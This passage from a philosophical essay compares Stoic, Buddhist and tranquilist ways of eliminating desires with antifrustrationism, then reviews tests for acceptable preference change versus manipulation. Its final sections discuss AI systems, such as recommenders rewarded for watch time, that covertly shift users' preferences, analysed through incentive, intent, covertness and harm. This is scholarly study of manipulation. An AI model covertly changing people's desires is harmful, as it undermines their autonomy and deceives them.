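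This advice depends on the Stoic view that an adult's desires are judgements rather than simply urges. According to *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics*, desiring a thing meant believing it to be good, and an impulse was the further judgement that a particular action was appropriate. On this theory, Clara's desire to study medicine is her belief that studying it would be good for her, and when she posts an application she is acting on the judgement that posting it is appropriate. Beliefs can be false, and a person can examine them. Something first strikes her as good or bad, which the Stoics called an impression, and she believes it only if she assents.

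Epictetus gave his students an exercise to begin when they left the house each morning. For each person they met, they were to ask whether what struck them about that person depended on the will. Suppose a student passes a man lamenting the death of his child. Without training, she would think at once that he is ruined. That thought combines a fact, that the child has died, with a judgement, that something bad has happened to the father. Death doesn't depend on the will, so by the Stoic rule it is neither good nor bad. The student accepts the fact but withholds her assent from the judgement. Next she meets a Roman provincial governor and is inclined to think him happy. His office doesn't depend on the will either, so she drops that thought too. Epictetus believed that students who did this from morning to night would make progress, but complained that most of them were alert only in the classroom.

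The *Handbook* tells beginners to go further and give up desire entirely for now. If they desire things outside their power they will be disappointed, and they don't yet have the virtues that they would be right to desire. They keep only their aversions to faults they can control. *Desire and impulse* reads the passage as showing that aversion can motivate action by itself. A beginner who is averse to being lazy or unjust still has a reason to work hard and treat people fairly.

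### Acting with a reservation

Beginners still pursue ordinary things, but Epictetus tells them to do so lightly and "with reservation". Seneca, an earlier Roman Stoic, gives examples, such as planning to sail if nothing prevents it.

Scholars disagree about what the reservation does. On one reading, which draws on Brad Inwood's work, it is part of what the person wants. For example, she wants to be healthy unless Zeus wills otherwise. If she stays well, she has what she wanted, and if she falls ill, Zeus must have willed it, so a want of this kind could never be frustrated.

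Brennan (2000), in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics*, argues that it would also be useless for a person to want to be healthy unless Zeus wills otherwise. The Stoics held that everything happens by the will of Zeus, so this want is bound to be satisfied whatever she does. It therefore gives her no reason to eat or to keep away from cliffs. She could equally want to be ill unless Zeus willed otherwise, and that want would be just as safe from frustration.

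Brennan instead places the condition in a belief. The person simply wants to be healthy tomorrow, and believes she will be unless something prevents it. If she wakes up ill, her want is frustrated, but she had allowed for the possibility and can let it go. The sage, the Stoics' ideal wise person, also replaces it with a want to be ill, because that is what has happened.

If the want to be healthy has strength 6, the sage's frustration score rises to 6 when she discovers her illness and returns to zero when she changes her mind, which Brennan thinks would happen almost immediately. The sage ends up wanting whatever is the case, much as people do when they leave Zinke's preference adjustment machine. Brennan suspects that this strategy already lies behind some verses by the early Stoic Cleanthes, in which Spirit tells Reason that it wants things to turn out as it desires. Changing either events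 or desires can make the two match, but on the Stoic view we control only our desires.

Epictetus describes how an ordinary student might prepare for a trip to the public baths. She should picture people splashing, shoving, insulting each other and stealing, then tell herself that she wants to wash and also to keep her will in its proper state, which she won't do if she gets upset. Suppose the first want has strength 3 and the second has strength 8. If she finds the baths closed and is furious, both are frustrated and her score is 11. If she calmly drops the idea of washing, her score is zero. The want about her will is a second-order preference that counts against clinging to a desire, whereas H, Clara's wish that nobody interfere with her ambition, counts against changing one.

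### Why a Stoic still looks after her health

The Stoics held that virtue is the only good and all that happiness consists in, and that only vice is truly bad. They called everything else "indifferent", but classed some indifferent things, such as health and wealth, as *preferred*, meaning that people should ordinarily pursue them. If health is not a good, though, it is unclear why anyone should pursue it. Klein, in *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents*, describes how ancient critics turned this into a dilemma. If health contributes to happiness, it is a good. If it doesn't, but is still worth pursuing, then happiness is not the only goal of action. The Stoics accepted neither conclusion.

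In *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, a chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus explains this attitude with examples from games and travel. A dice player can't control the throw, but he is responsible for using it skilfully. Ball players put all their care into throwing and catching, although none of them thinks the ball itself is good or bad. A ship's passenger can choose the captain, the crew and the day of sailing, and if a storm then comes, she has done her part. A Stoic Clara would study hard for the entrance examination and fill in the forms carefully. She would count it as a failure if she did either badly, but not if the school rejected her.

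She would also see nothing to celebrate in a place she had won by cheating. Epictetus similarly says that most people will congratulate a man on being acquitted at trial, but someone who understands such things will first ask whether he behaved well.

The comparison with games shows how someone can care about playing well without caring about the result, but it doesn't explain why a Stoic should aim at health rather than illness. Klein answers that health is evidence about what to do. Nature usually gives living things health, so looking after one's health is usually what nature's rational plan requires. Other knowledge can override that evidence. Chrysippus, one of the founders of Stoic theory, said that he would choose what was natural as long as he didn't know what was coming, but that he would want to be ill if he knew he was fated to be. He added that a foot, if it had a mind, would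 want to get muddy when the whole body needed it to. Klein offers this account as a reconstruction. It explains why concern for health never competes with virtue, but it gives a reason to pursue health only to people who think nature has a plan.

### How the method differs from deletion

If the training worked for Clara, her wish to study medicine would no longer add 5 to her frustration score, just as if a helper had deleted it. But she would have made the change herself, in response to an argument she could have rejected. Epictetus also recommends using argument to change other people's desires. He thinks Medea killed her children because she falsely believed it was to her advantage, and that anyone who could help her should have shown her the mistake.

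The Stoic aim also differs from the antifrustrationist one. An antifrustrationist objects to Clara's ambition only because it is unsatisfied. A Stoic thinks she is wrong to consider medical school a good, even if she gets in. A Stoic would therefore also have her revise her attachment to her home town, even though that wish is satisfied and she may never have to leave.

A Stoic also keeps some attitudes that increase frustration. Epictetus thought it right for students to feel remorse, because it spurs them to improve. Suppose a student is strongly averse to losing her temper but keeps losing it. A helper who wanted to minimize frustration could remove the aversion, but Epictetus would want her to keep it and work on her temper.

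The contrast isn't complete, because Epictetus often recommends his method as a way to prevent disappointment. When he tells beginners to suspend even the desire for virtue, he must still think virtue is good. He is telling them to put aside a correct desire because they can't yet satisfy it, which looks a lot like deleting the desire, if only temporarily.

### Keeping the method without the theory

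Someone who believes that health and children really are good can still use part of the method, the reservation. On Brennan's reading, it is only a realistic belief about the future, which anyone can have.

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that more of the Stoic method can be kept. Breakey uses the term "Hellenistic Adaptation" for losing a desire because having it, in one's situation, was not conducive to happiness. The Epicureans gave similar advice even though they disagreed with the Stoics about what is good, prizing pleasure and tranquillity, so the basic insight doesn't depend on Stoic ideas about value. Wanting what one is unlikely to get leads to anxiety and then disappointment. The wanting can itself be unpleasant, and the pursuit takes time and effort needed for other things. Clara could give up her ambition for these reasons while still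 thinking that medicine is a fine career.

Breakey thinks the fox in the fable does something different, concluding that the grapes are sour when his evidence shows only that he would be better off not wanting them. Breakey also believes that many of the cases Nussbaum and Sen describe are really resignation, in which the desire remains. One is that of Vasanti, who hated the abuse in her marriage but thought that women had to put up with it.

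Breakey's argument supports giving up a hopeless ambition or getting over a former lover, but it is less useful to the grieving father. Epictetus can tell him that nothing bad has happened, but that claim depends on the Stoic theory of value. Without that theory, Breakey can only tell him that he would feel better if he stopped wishing his child were alive, and few parents would consider that a good enough reason. Breakey allows exceptions when a person has commitments that count against adapting, and love for a child is surely one.

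The sage's welcome for illness is also hard to justify without Stoic theology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, Epictetus thought people should wholly accept their fate because it came from a divine intelligence that makes the world the best possible. Someone who doesn't believe this may have good reason to stop minding an incurable illness, but no obvious reason to want it.

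### Berlin and the contented slave

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin attacks the political use of such ideas. He distinguishes negative freedom, which is not being prevented by others from choosing as one does, from positive freedom, which is being one's own master. A tyrant may threaten a man with prison or with the death of those he loves. If the man no longer cares about these things, the tyrant can't use them to make him obey. Berlin calls giving up such attachments a retreat to an "inner citadel", and compares it to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg.

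Berlin thinks it is a sublime form of sour grapes to say that eliminating a desire is as good as satisfying it. This criticism is only partly fair to the Stoics. The fox in the fable despises the grapes because he can't reach them, while a Stoic would say that even grapes in her hand are not a good. But one reason she gives is that fortune could take them away, so her lack of control still affects her judgment. To answer Berlin fully, she needs a reason unrelated to control for denying that such things are good. Epictetus begins to give one when he says that such things can be used well or badly.

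Berlin's more influential objection is that if being free means being able to do what one wishes, a person who can do very little becomes free by wishing for less. A slave who wants nothing his master forbids would then be free, while someone with far more options but even greater ambitions would not. A tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want the life he designed for them. Berlin accepts that they might feel free, as Epictetus felt freer than his master, but says the tyrant would have created the opposite of political freedom.

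The original lecture described negative freedom as the area in which a person can do what he wants. Berlin corrected this in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), redefining freedom as the absence of obstacles to possible choices and activities, including those a person has no wish to pursue. He compared it to the number of doors open to a person, whether or not he wants to walk through them. Conditioning the slave opens no doors, so it doesn't make him any freer. The new definition requires some way of judging how much each door matters. Berlin thought this depended partly on a person's character and plan of life, so desires still have some influence on how free someone is.

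An antifrustrationist can accept this, because Berlin's argument is about freedom and the frustration score measures how well off people are. She can agree that the contented slave is not free and still give him a score of zero. But then the slave's lack of freedom counts as bad only if it frustrates somebody's preference, and his master may have made sure that it doesn't frustrate any of the slave's own preferences.

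Breakey, by contrast, thinks giving up desires can make a person more autonomous. Epictetus says that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master, so when you stop wanting it, you escape his power. This argument is convincing for a man who defies a tyrant's threats, but it doesn't apply to subjects the tyrant has conditioned, because he used his power over them to remove their wishes.

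Breakey also suggests that people would endorse most Hellenistic Adaptation on reflection, since most want to be happy and would approve of a change that helped. The exception is adaptation based on a mistake. Breakey's example, from the *Handbook*, is of young women who see that men value them only for pleasure and so place all their hopes in their appearance. If they knew more about other ways to be happy, they might not endorse those preferences. The same might be true of a slave who had never heard of anyone leaving his master.

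Breakey thinks even an adaptation that passes the test has limited political weight. It gives a person good reason to consent to something or refuse it for herself, but it does little to settle which opportunities other people should have. A woman may reasonably lose interest in a career in a country that makes one nearly impossible for women, but this is no reason to deny her daughters the chance. Likewise, one slave's contentment can't justify keeping anyone else in slavery. Respecting his own wishes doesn't require keeping him enslaved either, because he could be legally free to leave and still choose to stay.

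## The Buddhist account of ending craving

Epictetus blamed distress on false judgements about what is good. Buddhist teachers also thought people could free themselves from distress by changing their minds rather than the world, but they traced it to craving. The fullest early record of their teaching is the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, the main tradition of Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia. Its word for craving is *taṇhā*, which literally means drought or thirst, according to Webster's *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*.

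### From contact to craving

In *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, traditionally his first discourse after his awakening, the Buddha tells five monks to take a middle way between indulging the senses and tormenting themselves, then teaches them four truths. In the translation published by Access to Insight, the first truth lists what counts as suffering (*dukkha*, which also covers milder dissatisfaction), including birth, ageing, sickness, death, losing what one loves and not getting what one wants.

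Not getting what one wants is a frustrated preference, and for most people so are several other items on the first truth's list of forms of suffering. But according to the second truth, suffering originates in craving for sensual pleasure, for being or for non-being. According to the third, suffering ends when craving has ceased completely. The fourth is the path to that end, an eightfold training in understanding, conduct and meditation.

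On this account, a helper who makes the starving Ben want to die has only replaced his craving for food with a craving not to exist. Webster links this craving to the mistaken belief that there is a self for death to destroy, and to the general urge to escape whatever is unpleasant.

*MN 148 Chachakka Sutta*, a discourse on the senses, describes how a craving starts. The meeting of the tongue, a taste and awareness of the taste is called contact. Contact gives rise to a feeling, which gives rise to craving. The same sequence applies to the eye, ear, nose, body and mind, with thoughts as the objects of the mind. For example, if Clara passes a hospital and sees medical students her own age in white coats, the sight hurts and she longs to be one of them.

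Clara can't do much about the sight or the pang. *Majjhima Nikāya 149* explains why the ache follows. Someone who doesn't see a feeling as it actually is becomes inflamed with lust for it and for whatever produced it. Clinging then builds up, and craving grows. If she saw the pang clearly, as a passing feeling, she could have it without the ache. The training works on how she understands her feelings, so she doesn't have to avoid hospitals.

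### Craving and the desire to act

*The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of the book *Buddhadhamma*, distinguishes craving from a positive form of desire that spiritual practice depends on. It therefore treats the idea that a good Buddhist wants nothing at all as a misunderstanding.

The usual word for the positive form of desire is *chanda*, which Webster often glosses as a desire to act. Monks are supposed to arouse it to prevent bad states of mind and produce good ones. But *chanda* for sensual pleasure is the first of the five hindrances to meditation. A twelfth-century manual of Buddhist psychology classes *chanda* as ethically variable, which Webster takes to mean that its quality depends on the mental states that accompany it.

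Whether a desire is good depends on more than its object. Webster points out that wanting a drug to relieve acute pain is different from wanting the same drug for fun. Likewise, Clara might want to study medicine because she can't bear to be an office worker, or because she would like to treat sick people and is willing to try. If both desires have strength 5, the frustration score is the same for both.

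Buddhist texts do not always keep this contrast in their vocabulary. The *Nettipakaraṇa* describes a skilful *taṇhā* that leads to its own abandonment. In another text, a monk hears that someone else has achieved liberation and longs to achieve it too. The text calls this longing craving, and it eventually helps him to abandon craving. Webster accepts that craving can start a person on the path, but thinks *chanda* is much better suited to most of it.

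The texts also don't leave every ordinary preference in place. In the discourse about the longing monk, Ānanda, one of the Buddha's closest disciples, replies to a nun who seems to be offering herself to him. He tells her that craving can be used to overcome craving, but that sex can't be used to overcome sex. A monk is meant to give up sex rather than want it calmly.

### Wanting to stop wanting

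Trying to end desire seems self-defeating if it requires a desire to end desire. Herman, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, argues that both the desire for desirelessness and any further desire it produces add to the desire the seeker is trying to eliminate. Herman concludes that nobody can reach desirelessness by desiring it, and that a seeker who fully understands this stops trying and lets go. For Herman, this letting go is nirvana, the state of release that Buddhists aim for.

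In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, an ancient discourse in the Pali Canon, a visitor objects to Ānanda that a path that uses desire to abandon desire could never end. Ānanda asks whether the visitor had wanted to come to the monastery, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. The visitor says yes to both. Ānanda replies that, in the same way, a person who wants to become an *arahant*, someone fully liberated, loses that desire on becoming one.

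Alt, in *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, gives much the same answer. Someone told to jump has to bend her knees first, and she isn't disobeying when this moves her downwards. Alt also finds a gap in Herman's logic. Whales and elephants are kinds of mammal, but it doesn't follow that mammals can't be eliminated. Similarly, the desire for desirelessness may be a kind of desire without being permanent.

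In reply, Herman (1980), in *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism*, says the difficulty was always meant to be practical rather than logical. Herman compares it to what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it. Visvader (1980), in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"*, imagines a man who has been told to get rid of his tools and buy no more, but who can do so only by buying a tool-carrier, which he puts down at the end. Visvader thinks the last desire is much harder to put down than the carrier, because the student has come to rely on desiring to get things done. Some Buddhist schools try to break this habit by setting students baffling tasks, such as acting from "no-mind".

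I think Ānanda and Alt are right about the logic, and Herman and Visvader have a point about the practice. Similarly, the desire to fall asleep isn't contradictory, because it ends when sleep comes, but wanting sleep badly enough can keep a person awake. Webster thinks both sides mistakenly treat desire as a single thing. A practitioner who relies mostly on *chanda*, which needn't be anxious or grasping, has less to undo at the end, although Webster agrees that even the desire for nirvana has to go eventually.

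A helper with a pill has no such problem, because Clara would never need to want her desires gone.

### How this differs from antifrustrationism

Near the end of his essay, Fehige suggests comparing antifrustrationism with the teachings of the Buddha and the Stoics, among others. He says they all differ from it "in important respects", despite some similarities, but leaves a fuller account of these related views for another occasion.

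Buddhism and antifrustrationism differ on what counts as bad. According to traditional accounts, the Buddha grew up as Gotama, a sheltered young man with nearly everything he could want, until he encountered old age, sickness and death and realised that they would come to him too. If he had not thought about these things before, he may have had almost no preference frustration. On the Buddhist account, he was already in a bad state because he was attached to things that would not last. An antifrustrationist can say something similar by counting the frustrations he was likely to have later.

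Antifrustrationism and the Buddhist account are harder to reconcile when a preference is frustrated without causing suffering. Visvader expects an enlightened person to still want to drink tea, go for a walk or help other people. If there is no tea, her preference is frustrated, which is bad for her according to antifrustrationism. But if she isn't clinging to the idea of tea, the Buddhist account doesn't imply that she suffers. A wish about the day the last dinosaur died could also remain frustrated for ever without causing any *dukkha*.

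The two views also aim to remove different things. Kate's frustration score improves if she loses her wish for her sick son to recover, whereas Buddhist practice would have her give up clinging while still caring about him. She could go on wanting him to get well, sit up with him at night and call the doctor. If he died, her wish would count at full strength in the score, however calmly she bore the loss. The distinction between clinging and caring is hard to draw in practice. Webster quotes a classic meditation manual, the *Visuddhimagga*, on loving-kindness, which succeeds when it makes ill will subside and fails when it produces selfish affection. Many parents would find it hard to say whether they felt loving-kindness or selfish affection.

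Finally, in the Buddhist account, people have to end their own cravings. A teacher can instruct Kate, but she has to see her own feelings clearly, much as a Stoic student has to examine her own judgements. Fehige's ranking, by contrast, is the same whether Kate, a doctor or a stranger removed a preference.

### Tranquilism

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) turns some of these ideas into a modern theory of well-being that also draws on Epicurus. On this theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it. A craving is a consciously felt need for something about the present experience to be different, and stronger cravings make the moment worse.

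On Gloor's view, pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but it adds nothing once they are gone. He imagines someone lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. She learns that she could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life if she first walked through the cold for a minute, though she would remember none of it. A hedonist, who measures well-being by pleasure and pain, has a reason to send her out. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine for her to stay in bed, as long as she is comfortable and doesn't start longing for the pleasure.

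Gloor distinguishes cravings from preferences. Preferences are a person's goals, which she has even when she is asleep, whereas a craving exists only while she feels it. Gloor also separates cravings from desires based on reflection, such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's goals. This resembles the contrast between *taṇhā* and *chanda*, but Gloor bases it on whether a desire comes from a felt need or from thinking about goals. Monks are supposed to judge a desire by whether it leads towards liberation instead, and a carefully planned career in pursuit of wealth could fail that test.

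Tranquilism and antifrustrationism are often grouped together because neither recognizes any good that could make up for something bad. Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, places both in this family but distinguishes them because only on antifrustrationism can something outside a person's experience affect how well off she is. When friends distract the father whose daughter drowned, his preference is as frustrated as ever, but on tranquilism nothing is wrong for him while the distraction lasts. In Gloor's milder example, a worker longs to be at the beach but forgets about it during an enjoyable conversation with a colleague. Gloor thinks the conversation deals with the craving as well as going to the beach would have.

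So tranquilism has its own version of the equivalence between satisfying a desire and removing it. The equivalence even extends to unconsciousness, which Gloor counts among the best states because nobody in it feels that anything needs to change. Gloor says tranquilism is only a theory of how good experiences are, not a complete morality, and that it leaves room for people's goals to matter as well, including a wish to go on living. If it were a complete morality, it would be hard to object to killing a contented person painlessly.

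One objection is that some desires for absent things don't feel like a lack, since people often enjoy looking forward to a holiday. Gloor replies that someone enjoying the anticipation already feels good and isn't craving a different feeling. This is plausible for someone happily planning a trip, but less so for someone counting the days at a job she hates. Gloor also admits that the theory may be less convincing to people who often feel this kind of excitement or rarely have strong cravings.

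### A pill instead of the path

Suppose Clara, instead of training for years, could take a pill that made her content for an evening. Under tranquilism, that evening would be as good as one spent in successful meditation. Gloor includes drug-induced contentment among the states in which cravings do not easily arise. A Buddhist would value the pill less because it does nothing about the ignorance that turns feelings into craving, so Clara's craving could return when she passes the hospital tomorrow.

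A better test is a permanent pill that stops Clara from ever craving anything again but leaves her understanding herself no better than before. Visvader's reply to Alt suggests one objection, that eliminating particular desires achieves little while the ignorant, "desiring mind" remains. But if the pill kept that mind from ever producing another craving, it is less clear how the ignorance would harm her. She might still treat other people badly because she misunderstood them, though, since Buddhists count delusion and hatred, along with greed, as roots of bad action.

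Whether Clara herself would be missing anything depends on what the path is for. *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion* describes the middle way as producing vision and knowledge and leading to calm and awakening. If this knowledge is part of the goal, the pill does not fully achieve it. But Ajantaival reports that the philosopher Daniel Breyer interprets the Pali tradition as holding that well-being consists in the cessation of *dukkha*, and that everything else is good for people only as far as it contributes to that. On this reading, knowledge is valuable to Clara only as a means, and a pill that permanently ended her *dukkha* would seem to serve her just as well.

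We can also imagine a pill that gives her the understanding itself. It is hard to see how her condition would then be worse than that of someone who had meditated for thirty years. Herman allows that awakening need not come in stages, just as a child might skip crawling and one day get up and walk. Buddhists compare their teaching to a raft that a traveller leaves behind after crossing the river, and a traveller who found a bridge would not need the raft.

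If a helper slipped this pill into Clara's tea, a Buddhist who accepted Breyer's reading could agree that she was better off and still condemn the act. Unlike an antifrustrationist, the Buddhist needs no separate constraint to condemn it, because Buddhist ethics also judges an act by the state of mind behind it. A helper who drugged Clara out of impatience or a wish to control her would be acting from the greed, hatred or delusion that the path is meant to end. This objection is weaker if the helper acts purely from compassion, though the helper would still be deceiving her.

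## Tests for telling acceptable preference change from manipulation

Slipping a pill into Clara's tea is easy to condemn, but people change each other's desires all the time in ways that hardly anyone minds. Someone pays a therapist to weaken the fear of flying that keeps her from visiting her grandchildren. A teacher gets a seven-year-old who would rather be outdoors to love reading. Ann's parents steer her from singing to painting, and a friend later helps her and Ben to want the same honeymoon. Philosophers have proposed several tests that might permit changes like these and still rule out the pill.

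### Satisfy first, and change only what cannot be satisfied

Zinke thinks the singing and honeymoon cases refute any theory on which helpers may change only the world, not people's preferences. She argues that the value of satisfied preferences is appealing in itself, but that putting people's existing preferences before ones they could acquire needs further argument. She also dislikes the implications of her preference adjustment machine, so she sketches a priority rule. A helper should first try to satisfy people's actual preferences, counting only intrinsic and ideal ones, and should change them only if satisfying them is impossible.

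The rule gives the expected answers in her own cases. A helper may try to change what the teenage Ann and the honeymooners want, but has to feed the starving Ben.

The rule does less well in other cases. Nobody can bring back the drowned daughter, so under the rule someone should stop her father wishing she had lived. If a kiln owner refuses to pay women more, Jayamma's friends can't satisfy her wish for equal pay, so the rule implies that they should try to change it. The rule also seems too strict for teaching. The seven-year-old's wish to be outdoors is easy to satisfy, so under the rule her teacher should let her go, unless a calm and fully informed version of the child would rather read.

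When preferences conflict, the rule doesn't settle whose should change. Zinke remarks that many perverse desires are really conflicts, as when someone wants to torture a cat. A helper could end that conflict by curing the person of the desire or, in principle, by getting the cat to welcome the torture.

Zinke offers the rule only as an illustration and doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, because the rule seems to rest on autonomy. An antifrustrationist can justify the half that permits changing hopeless preferences, because removing them lowers the frustration score.

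The priority for satisfying preferences over deleting them does not follow. It only breaks a tie when both cost the same, and the theory counts against it when satisfying the preference costs more. Suppose a charity can spend its whole budget on getting Clara into medical school, or spend an afternoon talking her out of wanting to go and use the money for another applicant whose ambition is just as strong. Leaving aside any objection Clara has to interference, talking her out of it leaves the total score 5 points lower.

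### Influence that works only while it is hidden

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) looks instead at how a preference came about. On this account, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself only if she endorses her values, or would if she thought about them, and only if nothing has compromised the independence of her judgement. Covert influence compromises that independence. Colburn calls an influence covert if it would no longer explain the person's preference once she knew about it.

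The standard example of a change that fails this test comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, and people in the audience want ice cream in the interval. They think they want it because ice cream is delicious. If someone tells them about the frames, their explanation changes. They may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an alien craving.

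By contrast, a woman who is always hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can get as much to eat as possible. She passes the test because she knows why her tastes have changed. People who have never thought about where a preference came from also pass, as long as finding out wouldn't change it. Elster's fox fails because he couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach.

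The test also leaves room for some therapy. In a footnote, Colburn allows that someone who has failed to change her own desires might openly decide to have an expert change them by methods hidden from her.

Ann's parents are harder to classify. Their influence isn't covert if she would love painting just as much after learning what they were doing, but it seems to be covert if she would have thrown the brushes away. Many parents of teenagers would find this standard harsh, since Ann's parents did the same thing with the same kindness in both cases.

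The opposite problem is that Colburn's test doesn't rule out changes made by open force. Suppose a surgeon straps Clara down, explains the operation and removes her wish to study medicine. She knows exactly why she no longer has the wish, so the change isn't covert. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is enough, so the test can rule out a change but can't by itself show that one is acceptable.

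Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that it can do even that, arguing that Colburn never shows that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. The cinema example shows why someone might agree. If a woman enjoyed her raspberry ripple and shrugs when she hears about the frames, her preference doesn't seem defective, even if the cinema acted wrongly.

### Endorsement and coherence

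Donald Bruckner proposes that a preference that has adapted to a person's circumstances is worth pursuing if she endorses it on reflection. Zinke mentions this as another possible basis for a rule. Clara passes the test if she thinks over her lost interest in medicine and is glad of it, but an addict who reflects on his craving and wishes it gone does not.

It is hard to say how much reflection this takes. A moment's thought isn't enough, because people can endorse contradictory preferences without noticing the conflict. Nobody has full information about every alternative, so requiring it would be too demanding. Some people will also endorse a preference for suspect reasons, however long they reflect.

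Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong second-order preference not to have such disobedient wishes. She would approve if her reluctance faded, so the change would pass a test of endorsement. Friedman suggests that the woman might be more autonomous if she kept the reluctance and revised the wish to be obedient. Colburn's test can support Friedman because it applies to preferences at every level. If brainwashing explains the woman's wish to be obedient, that wish lacks independence.

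In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) proposes that character planning differs from sour grapes in leaving a person with a coherent set of preferences. As Colburn explains the view, someone with sour grapes changes her attitude to a particular thing without rethinking what she values in things of that kind, while a character planner can revise her reasons as well.

For example, suppose Clara decides that the medical school that rejected her is dreadful, but still admires others exactly like it. Her preferences don't fit together. They would if she came to value free evenings more than professional standing, and so ranked her office job above medicine, law and every other career with long hours. Colburn sets this test aside, following David Zimmerman's objection that it focuses on the content of preferences and so misses some important kinds of adaptation.

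It has a further weakness as a test for manipulation, because more thorough interference produces a more coherent result. A clumsy persuader who puts Clara off one medical school fails the test, but one who changes how she feels about hospitals, illness and hard work might pass.

### Being able to turn back

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) opens a series of posts by arguing that people's values are malleable. The series then argues that whether a change of values is legitimate depends on the process that produced it. The result is hard to use as a test, because someone whose values have changed will also judge the result differently.

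In three examples from the series, people develop the same love of jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz but becomes obsessed within weeks when a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos about it.

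Daniel directs the process himself and could stop at any point, so his change is legitimate. Elsa's change is not, because the cult's methods leave her little power to slow the process or change its course. Finley's case falls somewhere in between. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley did not set out to learn about jazz, and the algorithm served a company that profits when people keep watching.

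One objection is that some acceptable changes can't be halted midway, or not safely. A person could reasonably choose such a change knowing she can't turn back. The test would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, at least if people had no way to withdraw. Someone who cares mainly about results will think the test is too strict.

Leaving everyone's values as they are can also be harmful. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, holds that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes of value and preventing legitimate ones. For example, a system that kept giving Daniel what he already liked might never give him a reason to try jazz.

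### An editor who can also write the approval

Now suppose a helper can rewrite Clara's second-order preferences. Clara wants to study medicine, and she wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. The helper replaces the second wish with a wish to be content with office work. Clara still wants to study medicine, but now she regards this as a nuisance. She goes to a clinic and asks for help, and the helper removes the ambition.

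Considered alone, the second step looks just like therapy and passes every test, from endorsement to reversibility. Clara asked for the change, understands it and approves of it afterwards. Her preferences are consistent, and she could have her ambition restored whenever she liked, though she never wants to.

One remedy is to ask people earlier. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that a social media company could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on the platform next month, and take the answer into account. The company could also ask afterwards whether they approved of any change. Asking Clara the first question before the helper started would have exposed the scheme. But this depends on knowing when the influence began, and someone who has used a system since childhood may have no preferences from before that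 influence to consult. Requiring approval in advance would also rule out some good changes, since the teenage Ann would probably refuse to give up singing.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, recommend paying attention to people's preferences about how their preferences change. For example, someone might object to having their desires changed by pills but not by conversation. But the helper can change these preferences too.

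Franklin and colleagues also point out that standards for proper reflection depend on a person's preferences about her preferences. Many theorists assume that people think most clearly when they are calm and unhurried, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotionally moved. So the helper could change even what Clara counts as thinking something over.

Tests that look at the whole history of a change do better. Clara didn't direct the first step and had no chance to stop it, so on Ammann's approach the change is illegitimate however happy she is with it. It also fails Colburn's test if she would have lost the new second-order wish on finding out how she came to have it. But a skilled helper could tell her everything and also make sure that she had reasons for keeping the wish, much as some people in the cinema find their own reasons for wanting ice cream. Anyone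 applying a historical test would then have to trace where those reasons came from, which requires a record of what the helper did, and the frustration score doesn't include one.

### Four features of manipulation by AI systems

When a person manipulates someone, we can usually ask what the manipulator was trying to do. The aim is much less clear when the influence comes from software whose designers never planned it. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use, and find problems with each.

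The system may have an *incentive* to influence people, meaning that doing so would increase its reward in training. For example, a recommender system rewarded for watch time might get more reward by drawing people into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent so many hours on it. But a system can have an incentive without acting on it, and there is a remote chance that an untrained system could behave manipulatively without one. Incentives to influence people also exist in harmless cases, such as software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is supposed to change what pupils believe.

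*Intent* separates systematic influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but without this test, a system that hit on a harmful trick once while trying actions at random would count as manipulative.

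*Covertness* is the extent to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. People who know about the influence and accept it are being persuaded, and those who know about it but don't accept it are being coerced. The surgeon who operates on Clara openly is therefore better described as coercing her. Covertness is hard to measure by asking people, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may lead them to say they noticed something.

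The last feature is *harm*. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a view of what her life would otherwise have been like and a theory of what makes people better off. How she was at the start can't serve as the baseline, since people change anyway, often for the better. Estimating how she would have changed without the system is more promising, but for a recommender this could mean a feed in random order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. If the frustration score is used to measure how well off people are, a helper who deletes Clara's ambition, along with her objection to losing it, has not harmed her.

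### What European law prohibits

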